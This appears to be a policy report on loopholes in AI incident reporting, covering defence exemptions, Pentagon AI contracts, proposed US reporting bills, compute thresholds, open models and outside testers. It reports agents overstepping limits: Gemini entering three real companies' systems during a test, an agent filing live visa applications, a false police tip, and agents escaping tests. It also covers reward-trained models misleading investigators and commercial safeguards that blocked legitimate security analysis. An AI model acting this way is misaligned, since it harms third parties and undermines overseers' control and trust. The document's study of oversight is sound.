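| A company sells one surveillance system to both an intelligence agency and a police force | Yes, but not to the agency's national security use | The company |
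| An army buys an ordinary civilian product | Not to the military use | The company, for its civilian sales |

If an army lends the police a surveillance system for one riot, the Act covers the system during that riot. Constantino and van der Linden (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Systems Not Covered by the AI Regulation*, think such a system would probably count as high-risk. If so, the duty to report serious incidents would apply once the high-risk rules start in December 2027. But they ask whether anything guarantees that the new user will comply. The police would have no public record of the system's earlier failures, because the army never had to report them.

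The word "exclusively" keeps most suppliers inside the Act, since few sell only to armies, but the armies' own accidents probably still go unreported under it. Suppose a company sells the same image-recognition system to a border force and an army, and a fault in it injures a soldier. The company has to make the system comply, but the army's use of it is excluded, so the injury probably wouldn't lead to a report, even though the border force's copy has the same fault. This is an inference, because the recital does not mention incidents.

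Article 2(3) also refers only to AI systems, not to general-purpose models. On that wording, OpenAI keeps its reporting duty under Article 55 for a model it sells to both the public and a defence ministry. It is less clear whether it would have to report a failure during a military operation.

The hardest cases depend on what counts as national security. Vogiatzoglou (*The AI Act National Security Exception*, Verfassungsblog, 2024) points out that EU law defines it in nearly the same way as "public security", which the Act does cover. The EU's Court of Justice distinguishes the two by how serious and immediate the threat is, but a company building a system can't know which kind of threat its customer will face. Governments can exploit the overlap. Vogiatzoglou cites the Pegasus spyware scandal as a bad precedent, because states stretched the definition of national security to avoid EU oversight.

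Vogiatzoglou doubts that building a separate product for security agencies just to avoid the Act would be profitable. Useful AI typically starts as a commercial product, and the Act's requirements are fairly basic.

### What American rules on agency AI leave out

American federal rules exclude a type of computer system, the "national security system", rather than a purpose. By law, this means a system that an agency or its contractor uses for intelligence, code-breaking, commanding forces, weapons or other work critical to military and intelligence missions. Systems that handle classified information also count, but routine software for payroll or logistics generally doesn't.

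Under the White House budget office's April 2025 guidance on agency AI, memorandum M-25-21, agencies must test and monitor AI that could seriously affect people's rights or safety. The guidance does not apply to AI that is part of a national security system. An agency that uses a model to screen benefit claims may therefore have to assess the risks first, but the guidance sets no requirements for a military unit that uses the same model to choose targets.

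This exclusion frees agencies only from testing and monitoring, because they already had no general duty to report incidents. In *New AI Incident Reporting Program Proposed for DOD*, a June 2026 client alert from the law firm Wiley, Brown, Joe and colleagues noted that no federal programme comprehensively monitored AI incidents, even in civilian agencies.

### Why defence use has grown

The Pentagon has quickly expanded its use of commercial frontier models. In 2025 it announced contracts with four frontier AI companies, each worth up to $200 million. It then planned to give millions of service members, civilian employees and contractors a generative AI tool, GenAI.mil (Vincent, 2026, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*).

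In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued a strategy for the military to adopt AI much faster. He called for the military to use the newest models within 30 days of their public release, and told officials to add "any lawful use" terms to AI contracts within 180 days. A later White House directive set deadlines for military and intelligence agencies to buy and deploy AI, according to Axios' *AI+ Government*.

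The Pentagon broke publicly with Anthropic, which held one of the four 2025 contracts, over lawful use. Anthropic would not let the military use its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, while the Pentagon wanted to be free to use them for any lawful purpose. Early in 2026 the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and the company challenged the label in court. The May agreements, which allow "lawful operational use" on classified networks, were with SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. In October, Vincent reported that the dispute with Anthropic was continuing.

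### Did reporting exemptions play a part?

No published source shows a developer moving a project into defence work to avoid reporting incidents, and other motives probably explain the growth in defence work.

The timing is one reason to doubt that the companies took on defence work to avoid reporting. The Pentagon announced the four contracts in June and July 2025, before California passed SB 53 in September, so no American state yet required these companies to report anything. The AI Act already existed, but its defence exclusion was little use to companies that sold the same models to the public.

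A defence contract gives a developer only a limited exemption. OpenAI would still have to report to the states if a loss of control over a frontier model caused a death, even if the customer was the Air Force.

Avoiding reporting also seems an unlikely motive given the sums involved. A contract worth up to $200 million is attractive with or without a reporting exemption, while reporting cost only about $40,000 a year per deployment in the earlier invented example, including lawsuits.

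The companies and the Pentagon fought in public over limits on how AI could be used, not over incident reporting. Anthropic gave up defence work to keep its limits, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that developers see the Pentagon as a way to avoid regulators. The Pentagon's demand, budget and terms of use explain these events well enough without any reporting exemption.

The lack of evidence for displacement is only limited reassurance, though, because outsiders are least able to see displacement into classified work. If a company moved a team and its model from a civilian unit to a defence one, probably only an insider or a cleared inspector could find out.

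The share of AI deployments that goes unreported can also grow without anyone trying to avoid a report. Suppose defence agencies report nothing, and their share of a country's AI deployments rises from 2% to 20% because the army wants more AI. The authorities would then get no reports from 20% of deployments, up from 2%.

The Anthropic dispute moved some work from Anthropic, which refused certain uses, to developers that accepted the Pentagon's terms. This is a kind of displacement, but the Pentagon's terms caused it, not a reporting law. It is unclear whether the move made anyone less safe, since the other developers may have their own limits or safeguards.

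### A reporting channel inside the Pentagon

The Pentagon may soon have to collect incident reports itself. In late May 2026, a House subcommittee proposed a programme to record and fix AI failures across the Defense Department, as part of the annual defence policy bill for fiscal year 2027. Brown and colleagues describe the draft, which covers two kinds of event:

- an AI incident, in which a system causes or could foreseeably cause unintended harm, operates outside its approved limits, or performs materially worse than before;
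- an AI vulnerability, meaning a weakness that could affect a mission, create a safety risk or lead to unauthorised behaviour.

This definition is much wider than California's. It includes near misses and applies from development and testing through to operation. If Congress passed it, the military would have a broader definition of an AI incident than state laws set for the frontier developers they cover.

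The draft is vague about who would have to report. It would let service members, civilian employees, contractors and subcontractors make protected reports, but the protection is limited. A person who reported in good faith would not face adverse contract action "on the basis of that report alone", so a company could still lose its contract over the fault it had reported. Brown and colleagues think contractors might become more hesitant to share unfinished models with the government. That is plausible, although their firm, Wiley, advises government contractors and so has reason to stress the burden on them.

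Congress was still working on the defence bill on 3 December 2026, so the programme could change or disappear before the bill becomes law.

In October, Senators Jim Banks and Kirsten Gillibrand proposed a separate bill, the Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act, aimed at the companies that supply the models. It would apply to contractors with AI deals worth $100 million or more with the department. According to Vincent, they would have to:

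- report national security incidents, such as the theft of model weights, within 72 hours of discovering them;
- report material vulnerabilities and worrying model behaviour within seven days of discovering that the problem is material;
- disclose their security practices, who has access to the weights, and past cases in which models evaded safeguards or acted without being prompted;
- certify at least every 90 days that this information is still accurate and complete.

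The $100 million threshold applies to the size of a deal, so a small firm with a $5 million contract for a dangerous system would be exempt. The 2025 contracts were worth "up to" $200 million each, and a company might fall below the threshold if the department counted only the money actually spent.

The House programme could collect reports from the models' users, and the Senate bill could add reports from developers. Together they would fill part of the reporting gap on classified networks, where users see the failures but developers may be the only ones who know how to fix them.

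### The White House asks for reports

In September 2026, AI company leaders signed a White House accord on "super intelligence", the administration's term for very advanced AI. President Trump called the accord "morally binding". He also set up a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, under Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence.

The task force's first case came within days. Anthropic disclosed that a model it was testing had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through a live State Department website, after a practice version of the form failed to load. Nobody processed the applications, and Anthropic itself told the government about them. The task force then declared that AI developers must disclose incidents immediately (Hoefer, 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*). Its leaders warned companies that "delayed notification" would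 "not be tolerated".

The warning had no clear legal force. Merken and Scarcella (2026) explain in *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* that American law doesn't broadly require developers to publicly disclose dangerous model behaviour that hasn't yet caused concrete harm. The task force discussed no new laws or rules at its first formal meeting on 15 October, according to a Bloomberg report cited by Stan (2026) in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. The task force's 120 days run until about 12 February 2027.

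At that meeting, the task force chose Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, to design how AI companies will report breaches, hacks, jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards) and other problems.

Michael will have to decide when the reporting period starts. In July, another Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police. Anthropic noticed in late September and told the police in early October. A rule requiring immediate disclosure might have led Anthropic to tell them a few days sooner, but it would not have shortened the two months before Anthropic noticed.

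The day after the meeting, three agencies published voluntary practices for handling incidents that occur while developers train and test AI agents. The agencies were the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which develops technical standards. Hoefer explains that their main term, "control incident", means an event in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody told it to take, and in doing so compromises the controls that limit its task or keep humans in charge. An event counts even if it affects nobody outside the company, but it generally doesn't count if an attacker tricked the agent into acting.

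The practices also define near misses and give companies a way to share both kinds of event with the three agencies. Companies should keep logs that nobody can secretly alter, reconstruct what the agents did, find the root cause, and strengthen their controls before restarting the system.

The table compares how four sets of rules would treat events that hurt nobody and cause small financial losses. The House and Senate columns apply only if the proposals become law and cover the system or company involved.

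| Event | California's law | House draft | Senate bill | Federal practices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thieves copy a model's weights | No report | Perhaps, as a vulnerability | Report within 72 hours | Not a control incident |
| An agent leaves its test and enters another company's systems | Report only if it meets the deception test | Within the definition | Probably report within seven days | Voluntary report |
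| An agent nearly escapes from its test | Report only if it meets the deception test | Within the definition if harm was foreseeable | Report if it reveals a material weakness | Voluntary report |

The voluntary practices would have covered the Hugging Face breach, and probably the warning signs that one of OpenAI's teams saw in late May. But OpenAI could have ignored these practices without breaking any law.

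On 3 December the White House published five commitments, with deadlines, by SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists them. By the end of December, each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce a plan for technical controls. By the end of January, it is to have minimum standards for those controls and aim to hold a board committee meeting on compliance. None of the commitments is about incident reports.

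### The proposal to limit liability

The task force also discussed making it legally safer to report, but accounts differ on who would benefit. According to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* (2026), Michael talked about progress on national reporting standards for AI developers at a meeting on 12 November. Officials also discussed how to let providers of critical infrastructure, such as banks and energy companies, report attacks "without fear of legal consequences". Reuters did not mention any protection for AI developers.

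Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, a news item on a software company's website, went further, reporting that the task force had urged agencies to limit AI companies' regulatory liability for at least 12 months if they voluntarily report critical incidents. This account is less reliable because it dates the meeting to 14 November, a Saturday, but also says it took place on a Thursday. A later update from the think tank CSIS, listed by Newsroom America, refers to task force recommendations on "cyberattack liability", which suggests that some recommendation exists but does not show whom it protects.

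If an AI agent breaks into a hospital's computers, protecting the hospital encourages the victim to report, while protecting the developer encourages a report from the party that caused the breach, which may be the only one that can explain it. Protecting the developer could also weaken one of its reasons to be careful. In October, the administration embraced legal liability as a way to enforce AI safety, according to Eastland (2026), in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*.

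Even under the broader version, agencies could only agree not to penalise a company themselves. That wouldn't stop the hospital from suing, so the company would still have a reason to keep quiet. Permanent protection from private lawsuits would need a law. Even the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which gives companies some legal protection when they monitor for and share information about digital threats, was due to expire in December 2026.

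### Should a large customer receive the reports?

Michael's job is to design the process, but that does not determine who will receive the reports. The voluntary practices already name as recipients the NSA, which is part of the Defense Department, and two civilian agencies, NIST and CISA.

There is a good case for sending reports to the Pentagon. It has technical experts with security clearances and can handle details that would help an enemy if leaked. It also relies on these models, so it has a strong reason to find out how they fail. It has more leverage than most regulators, since a supplier that hid a serious fault could lose a very large contract.

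That leverage is also the main objection, because a developer that reports a fault to its customer gives that customer a reason to demand a lower price or choose a competitor. Anthropic's position is worse, because it would be giving evidence of its failures to a department that has labelled it a security risk. Even if Pentagon officials never misused a report, a company's lawyers might tell it to disclose as little as possible.

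The Pentagon also has reasons to overlook some problems. Officials ordered to deploy new models within 30 days may not want to hear that a model isn't ready. A military might see an unexpected hacking ability as useful, while a developer would treat it as a hazard. If the Pentagon received reports about failures in its own use of AI, it would be judging itself, as the old nuclear weapons agencies did.

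Aviation offers a way to separate these roles. American pilots can send confidential safety reports to NASA, which runs the system for the FAA but can't take away a pilot's licence. A civilian body such as NIST could likewise receive AI incident reports and pass urgent security details to the Pentagon. Rules could bar contracting officers from seeing reports unless a fault affected a system the department already used. A department investigating its own supplier would also not meet GovAI's recommendation that investigations be independent.

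For now, the choice of recipient affects only voluntary reports, so developers must still report to the states. It would matter much more if Congress made federal reports mandatory and the states accepted them in place of state reports.

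## Is risky AI work moving to small developers, open models and outside testers?

Most companies that supply frontier models to the Pentagon are large enough to be subject to every duty in the state AI laws. Thousands of smaller firms also train, modify or test AI, and most don't have to report anything that goes wrong. Many don't train their own models, so the laws don't count them as developers.

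### How lawmakers set the thresholds

The figure of 10^26 computing operations is older than the state laws. President Biden used it in an October 2023 executive order that required developers to report very large training runs to the federal government. The order set a much lower threshold, 10^23 operations, for models trained mainly on biological data. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. SB 1047, the California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, also used 10^26, along with a training cost of more than $100 million. SB 53 kept the 10^26 figure but has no lower threshold for biology.

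The revenue threshold changed late in the drafting of SB 53. California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for a hearing two days before the legislative session ended, lists the changes that lawmakers had made to meet opponents' concerns. Several affected who reports and what:

- the revenue threshold for a "large" developer rose from $100 million to $500 million;
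- models below the computing threshold dropped out of the bill;
- some kinds of critical safety incident now had to involve actual harm;
- the attorney general lost a proposed power to adjust which developers the law covers.

Raising the revenue threshold had little effect on incident reporting. A company with a frontier model and $300 million in revenue would have counted as a large developer under the earlier draft. Under the final law, it is exempt from the extra duties of large developers but must still report incidents. Few companies are in this position, because a training run of 10^26 operations costs so much. The most likely example is a well-funded startup with few customers.

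The computing threshold matters more than revenue. A company with $10 billion in revenue has no duty to report if its models all stay below 10^26 operations, though the law encourages it to.

The requirement that an incident cause actual harm probably kept more incidents out of the record in 2026 than either threshold did, because it applies to the largest developers too. Scott Wiener, the senator who wrote SB 53, now considers it a mistake that the law did not cover the OpenAI hack (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). New York's law narrowed in a similar way from an earlier version that had broader incident reporting and banned deploying models that posed unreasonable risks (Carnegie Endowment, 2026).

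California's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027, and every year after, whether to update the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer. Only the legislature can act on its advice. Congress could also override the state thresholds, for example by passing the FRONTIER Act, introduced in July 2026.

### Why computing power is becoming a worse measure of danger

A computing threshold is convenient because developers can work out before training whether a model will cross it. More training has also usually produced more capable models, but developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less.

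As an invented example, suppose the computing needed for a given hacking ability halves every year, so that training a model with that ability takes 2 × 10^26 operations in 2025 and 5 × 10^25 in 2027. The developer who trains it in 2025 must report incidents. The one who trains it in 2027 need not, even though the two models are equally dangerous and neither developer has tried to avoid the law.

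The Chinese company DeepSeek is a real example. A common rule of thumb puts the operations used in training at six times the number of parameters the model uses at once, multiplied by the number of tokens (pieces of text) in its training data. DeepSeek published both figures for its V3 model, released in December 2024:

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10^24

DeepSeek trained its V3 model with about a thirtieth of the computing power set as the American threshold and a third of the European one. In January 2025 it released R1, which it built by training V3 further. R1 roughly matched OpenAI's o1 on maths and coding tests, four months after OpenAI released a preview of o1. The European Commission can declare that a model poses systemic risk even if it falls below the threshold. California's lawmakers struck out their nearest equivalent, a power for the attorney general.

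Small models can also learn from large ones, through distillation. DeepSeek used R1 to prepare about 800,000 examples and trained several smaller models on them. One of these, with 32 billion parameters, solved 72.6% of the problems in a difficult school maths competition. The same starting model solved 47% when DeepSeek trained it by trial and error, without R1's examples. The AI Act's recitals suggest counting the computing used to write the examples, but even that leaves out the computing used to train the larger model.

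A company can also distil a competitor's model without permission, by asking it huge numbers of questions and training on the answers. According to *Scaling Securely*, a page of policy recommendations from the think tank IAPS, the White House and Congress have begun to act against this, though gaps remain. Both treat distillation as theft, but it also weakens any safety rule based on the size of a training run.

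Using more computing power to run a model has a similar effect. If a small model has a 5% chance of breaking into a system on each independent attempt, its chance of succeeding at least once is 64% after 20 attempts and more than 99% after 100. The extra attempts don't change the model's legal status, because they don't change its training.

An AI agent's abilities depend on its tools as well as its model. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) reports that people had deployed and downloaded hundreds of thousands of agent tools by early 2026. Half of the downloaded agents could operate in unconstrained environments, and most of those could take actions such as browsing the web or controlling a computer. A three-person firm can connect someone else's model to a bank account and a web browser without training a model itself, so it stays far below any threshold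 based on training compute.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, make this easier. The best of them are Chinese and now some months behind the strongest closed models. An ability that worries regulators when a large developer first reports it may therefore be freely available within a year. In June 2026 researchers at the University of Toronto showed that publicly available models, running on ordinary devices, could power a computer worm that changes its strategy as it spreads. Their experiment shows that a dangerous project no longer needs a frontier developer's help, though it isn't evidence that anyone has released such a worm.

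The threshold still has some value because the largest training runs tend to produce the most capable models, where new dangers will often appear first. It is better at identifying developers who may give early warning than at identifying everyone who can cause serious harm.

### What the developer of an open model cannot see

A closed model runs on computers that its developer controls or can monitor. If a customer uses it to attack a hospital, the requests leave a record, and the developer may notice the attack. When someone downloads an open model and runs it on their own machines, the developer gets no record of what it does. The user can also retrain the copy to remove its safeguards and pass it on under a new name.

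The state laws don't exempt open models. A developer that published a frontier model would probably have to report a death caused by someone else's copy of it, because California's duty covers any critical safety incident "pertaining to" the developer's frontier models. But the 15-day reporting period starts only when the developer discovers the incident, which may never happen. The person running the copy has no duty to report.

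New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, anticipated part of this problem in a memo reproduced by Longterm Wiki. She said that when an unaffiliated third party has modified a model, the developer's incident report may describe its own limitations. This is fair to the developer, which can't explain what it didn't see, but the state may learn little more than that an incident occurred.

In Europe, the AI Act relaxes some documentation duties for open models but still requires incident reports for those that pose systemic risk. This requirement may be harder to enforce. Cerqueira Da Costa (2026), in *Free, Open, and Untouchable*, points out that providers declare their own computing figures and decide for themselves whether they qualify as open source. Of the Chinese open models in a review the article cites, 88% were accessible in the EU and 97% had permissive licences, but only 12% disclosed basic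 information about their training data.

A developer with no office, assets or revenue in Europe also has little reason to fear a European fine. Cerqueira Da Costa compares such developers to Clearview AI, an American facial recognition company that has refused to pay about €100 million in European privacy fines. The commentary dates from April 2026, before the AI Office could enforce its rules, so the doubts about enforcement are a prediction. The prediction is plausible because a regulator can't recall a model file that thousands of people have already copied.

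Open models have safety benefits too. When Hugging Face investigated the July break-in, its staff first tried commercial models, but the models' safeguards blocked the work. They then analysed the attack with an open model on their own computers, according to *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research*. Overcautious safeguards, not an exemption from reporting, moved this sensitive work to a model that no developer could monitor.

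### Gemini's mistake and the outside tester

Large developers also hand some of their most dangerous tests to other companies. In May 2026 one such company, Irregular, gave Google's Gemini model a "capture the flag" exercise, in which it had to retrieve information from a fictional company's software. The model had internet access, which Irregular had not intended, and the fictional company shared its name with a real one. Sabin (2026), in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*, reports that Gemini got into three real companies' systems. It got into the first by guessing passwords and the other two by using login details from a public repository.

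Google says the model stopped each time, and *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry* (Kerns, 2026) reports that it took no information.

Irregular says it told the relevant developers in late July, about two months after the tests. Google confirmed the breaches publicly on 18 September, after the Wall Street Journal asked about them. That was about four months after the tests, and Google had known for nearly half of that time.

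Google had contacted the three companies but did not think it had to tell the public, according to The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *Google Says Gemini Guessed Its Way Into Three Real Companies' Websites* (2026), Google described the episode as "mistaken identity" and not "misalignment", which is when a model pursues goals its developer didn't intend. The distinction is useful to anyone trying to improve Gemini but less useful to the three companies, because an AI agent entered their systems without permission in either case.

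Probably nobody was required to report the incident to California. Google is a large developer, but nobody was hurt, the damage was far below $1 billion, and a model that misunderstands its task is not deceiving its developer. Irregular would not have had to report even if someone had died, unless it had trained a frontier model itself. Connecticut's new frontier law, parts of which took effect in October, defines a cyberattack as unauthorised access that also impairs data or a system. Gemini's access was unauthorised, but nothing suggests that it impaired either.

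Google's position in Europe is less clear, because of the same dispute over testing that followed the Hugging Face breach. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) quotes the Commission as saying that providers must assess and reduce systemic risks "across the entire lifecycle of the model". But Gianmarco Gori, a researcher at Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that experts had not agreed how far the AI Office can act before a model's release. Even if the Act covers tests before release, three intrusions in which the model took nothing may not amount to a serious incident. It is not publicly known whether Google told the AI Office about them. In October, *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) described the Office's inquiries as concerning OpenAI and Anthropic.

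A broader California law would have solved only part of the problem. If the law had covered unauthorised access by a model, Google would have had to report the breaches by mid-August, about five weeks before the public found out. But the 15-day reporting period would have started only when Google discovered the breaches, so it would not have included the two months before Irregular told Google.

Those two months also mattered to other developers. Constantin (2026) reports in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* that Irregular has confirmed that one issue in its tests caused breaches involving Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta models. (OpenAI's Hugging Face breach was separate.) The breaches were largely the result of one badly configured test, but because the four companies disclosed them one at a time over seven weeks, it looked as if four developers had lost control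 of their models. A regulator with a report from Irregular could have seen the shared cause at once.

There is no sign that the developers used Irregular to avoid reporting. Handing over the test did not free Google from any existing duty. It also gave Google little extra protection from lawsuits or prosecution, since Fischer and Presta say companies already mostly bear no responsibility when their agents break out and hack, partly because American hacking law requires intent. SB 53 requires large developers to explain how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. There is good reason for the law to encourage outside tests, which are more independent than a developer's own, but it does not require the testers to report.

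Lawmakers could close this gap by starting the developer's deadline when its tester learns of an incident. Developers would then have a strong reason to require prompt notice in their contracts with testers. The rule might lead some developers to keep tests in-house, where they control the information, but a short grace period for testers to notify them would reduce that incentive.

### Reporting along the supply chain

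CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that the state laws place duties on model developers and not on the other companies that use the models. In their October 2026 memo responding to New York's RAISE Act, Matias and Zhang say incident reporting should cover the whole supply chain. The table shows what each party is likely to notice.

| Party | What it may notice | Duty to report under the state laws |
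|---|---|---|
| Developer of a closed frontier model | Suspicious use on servers it controls | Critical safety incidents |
| Developer of an open frontier model | Only what others tell it or make public | The same, but it may never learn of an incident |
| Firm that modifies and hosts a small open model | Misuse by its own customers | None |
| Firm that builds an agent on another company's model | What the agent did with its tools | None |
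| Business that uses the agent | Damage to its own systems or customers | None |
| Outside tester | Failures during tests | None |

Matias and Zhang would base the rules on an agent's autonomy, its tools and where people use it, rather than on computing power. They argue that some parties now have a reason to avoid reporting, and they would make reporting less burdensome. They also want rules on conflicts of interest, and common standards for what counts as an incident and how to analyse one. Without such standards, one firm might report every failed task and another only lawsuits, so nobody could compare their reports.

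They also warn that developers train many models by rewarding them for success, which can reward them for misleading the people who test them or investigate their failures. Scientists don't yet have reliable methods to prevent this. An agent's own account of an incident is therefore poor evidence, and a small firm may have little other evidence unless it keeps independent logs.

One objection is that such a rule would burden thousands of firms and produce little useful information. Suppose it covered 50,000 firms, each with a 2% chance of a reportable incident in a year. If each of the 1,000 reports took $15,000 of staff time, they would cost $15 million in total. Every firm would also have to keep logs and train staff to recognise an incident. At $2,000 a firm, that would add $100 million, most of it spent by firms that had no incident that year. If the regulator learned something new from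 one report in 50, each useful report would cost nearly $6 million.

These figures are invented, but they suggest that the fixed costs are a bigger problem than the reports. A narrower rule could cover only firms whose agents can act on other people's systems without a human approving each step. With 2,000 such firms, the fixed costs would fall to $4 million. Matias and Zhang's criteria could help identify these firms, but autonomy is much harder to measure than the size of a training run, and a firm might argue that an employee who clicks "approve" without checking counts as human control.

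Other firms in the chain could be required only to tell their supplier when something goes badly wrong. A model developer that heard from 40 customers about the same fault could send the state one report. This would not work for open models, because their users may have no relationship with the developer. Those users would need a way to report directly to a public body.

Ebers, a critic of the RAISE Act, argues instead that it puts too much responsibility on model developers, who have little ability to predict what happens downstream. He thinks lawmakers should either regulate the whole chain or wait until the risks are clearer. Waiting makes some sense for rules about liability or design, but less for incident reporting, because reports are one of the main ways to find out what the risks are.

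### Exemptions or cheaper capability?

Risky AI work is probably spreading to small developers and users of open models, but mostly because capable AI is getting cheaper and easier to obtain. None of the three cases here looks like work that moved because of reporting exemptions. DeepSeek trained V3 nine months before SB 53 became law, the Toronto researchers used models that anyone could already download, and developers had good reasons to hire Irregular whether or not it had to report.

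The exemptions still affect how much of this work the authorities can see. If the threshold stays at 10^26 while the computing needed for a dangerous ability falls, more dangerous work will be exempt each year, even if no developer tries to avoid reporting. Some developers may also be planning smaller training runs to avoid reporting, and this could go unnoticed because they have no reason to explain their choice.

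Better data could separate the two explanations.

| Evidence | What avoidance would look like | What cheaper capability would look like |
|---|---|---|
| Size of training runs before and after the laws | A new cluster below 10^26, like the one below the $75 million threshold in financial reporting | More capable models at every size, with no new cluster |
| Growth of small and open models in countries with no reporting law | Slower than where a law applies | About as fast as where a law applies |
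| Dangerous tests by outside firms | The same staff and models move to an outside firm soon after a duty begins | Outside and internal testing grow together |
| Reasons in internal planning documents | Reporting costs or the legal threshold | Price, speed or customer demand |

The first comparison needs honest computing figures from developers below the threshold, which the state laws do not currently require them to supply. The last comparison needs evidence from a whistleblower, a court case or an investigator with legal powers.

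It would be much easier to find out whether the threshold still separates dangerous models from safer ones. Every six months, a public testing body could give the same hacking and biology tests to the best models trained with fewer than 10^26 operations. If one of them matched a frontier model whose abilities had worried the authorities a year earlier, lawmakers would know the threshold was out of date, whatever the developer's reason for staying below it.

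## Which exemptions for national security, defence and government can be defended?

Lawmakers exempt smaller models because they expect them to be less dangerous. Governments instead defend the military's exemption by arguing that reports could reveal secrets, slow urgent work or interfere with powers that a constitution gives to somebody else. These can be good reasons, but most support a narrower exemption than the ones now in force.

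### Five questions to ask

The following questions test whether an exemption is wider than the reason for it.

1. Does the reason apply to reporting itself, and not only to other rules? An army may have good grounds for refusing to let a civilian regulator approve its weapons in advance. Those grounds don't explain why it should tell nobody when one misfires.
2. Is there a substitute channel? If an inspector with a security clearance receives a secret report, somebody outside can still learn from the accident.
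3. Does the exemption cover sensitive information or a whole class of actor? A rule that protects a submarine's position leaves most of a navy's incidents reportable. A rule that exempts the navy also covers its payroll software.
4. Can someone outside check its use? No public figures showed how often agencies used the ADS-B exemption.
5. Could the harm fall on people outside the exempt body? If so, the body has less reason to look for the problem itself.

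An exemption can't be defended if the reason for it doesn't apply to reporting. If the reason does apply, the answers to the other questions show what form the exemption should take. Independent checks matter most when people outside the exempt organisation could get hurt.

The reason given for an exemption may not justify everything it covers. The EU's AI Act excludes defence uses from both its product rules and its duty to report incidents. Recital 24 justifies this partly on the ground that international law is a better framework for regulating AI in the use of lethal force. That is a sensible reason not to apply ordinary product rules to a missile, but it has little to do with whether anyone should be told that the missile's software failed.

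### Operational details of classified systems

Suppose a navy's AI system for finding submarines stops working in very cold water. An enemy who read a full report would learn where to hide its submarines, and the navy might need years to fix the fault. The report itself would create this danger, so the argument for secrecy clearly applies to reporting.

But secrecy doesn't justify leaving a report unwritten, because the government can limit who reads it. An inspector with a security clearance could read about the submarine system, just as a state official with one could have read about the mercury at Oak Ridge. The navy can often also describe the general fault without revealing the secret. For example, it could tell engineers elsewhere that a certain kind of model fails on unfamiliar sensor data without saying that the data came from submarines.

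US securities law already protects information in this way. An SEC rule forbids the disclosure of classified information and overrides a company's duty to tell investors about a cyberattack, according to an article on the legal site Mondaq. A defence contractor must leave out any classified information, but it must still tell investors about the attack.

### How American companies delay disclosing a cyberattack

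The same securities rules allow a delay when information is dangerous but not classified. Since December 2023, most listed companies have had to publish a notice within four business days of deciding that a cyber incident is "material", meaning important to investors. A company can wait if the Attorney General finds that publication would pose a substantial risk to national security or public safety. Guidelines from the Department of Justice (2023) describe how it gets permission:

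1. The company contacts the FBI, directly or through another agency such as CISA, and explains why disclosure would be dangerous. It should do this even before it has decided that the incident is material, because the Attorney General has to act before the four days run out. The FBI won't process a late request, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *FBI Offers Pathway to Request Delay of SEC Cybersecurity Incident Disclosures*.
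2. The FBI checks its own records, consults other agencies and sends the Justice Department an evaluation.
3. The department decides, and tells the SEC in writing how long the delay lasts and which facts it covers. It might let a company withhold the nature of an attack but not its date.
4. When the delay ends, the company has four business days to publish, even if it is still waiting for an answer to a request for more time, as Skadden (2023) points out. The same deadline applies if the department decides early that the danger has passed.

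| Period | Maximum length | What the Attorney General must find |
|---|---|---|
| First delay | 30 days | Substantial risk to national security or public safety |
| Second delay | 30 days | The risk continues |
| Final delay | 60 days | Extraordinary circumstances and a continuing risk to national security |
| Anything longer | Set by the SEC | A need for further delay, which the SEC must then approve by its own order |

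The department considers the danger of disclosing an incident rather than the danger of the incident itself. It expects few delays in disclosure, because a company can usually describe an attack in general terms without helping anyone repeat it. The main grounds for delay are that the flaw the attackers used has no fix yet, the system holds sensitive government information, repairs to critical infrastructure are under way, or publication would spoil a government operation or expose a confidential source.

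At least two large companies have used the delay. One was AT&T, which lost customers' phone records. An outsider could often match these records to names with online tools (AT&T, 2024). The department approved delays on 9 May and 5 June 2024, and AT&T published its notice on 12 July.

The second company, F5, makes equipment that manages and protects network traffic for businesses and governments. According to CyberScoop's *F5 discloses breach tied to nation-state threat actor*, F5 discovered on 9 August 2025 that hackers had entered its systems, and the hackers had taken some of its source code and details of flaws it was still fixing. F5 (2025) gives 12 September as the date of the department's approval. The company told the public on 15 October, 67 days after the discovery.

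F5's customers had a long wait of 67 days. Internet scans had found more than 260,000 exposed F5 systems worldwide, according to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler (2025). CISA issued an emergency directive to federal agencies on the day F5 went public, according to Senator Bill Cassidy's letter to the company. But F5 released fixes along with the news, and an earlier announcement might have drawn more attackers to flaws that customers could not yet repair. F5 said it knew of no attacks that used the stolen information. The delay therefore looks defensible, though about half of it had passed before the department approved it.

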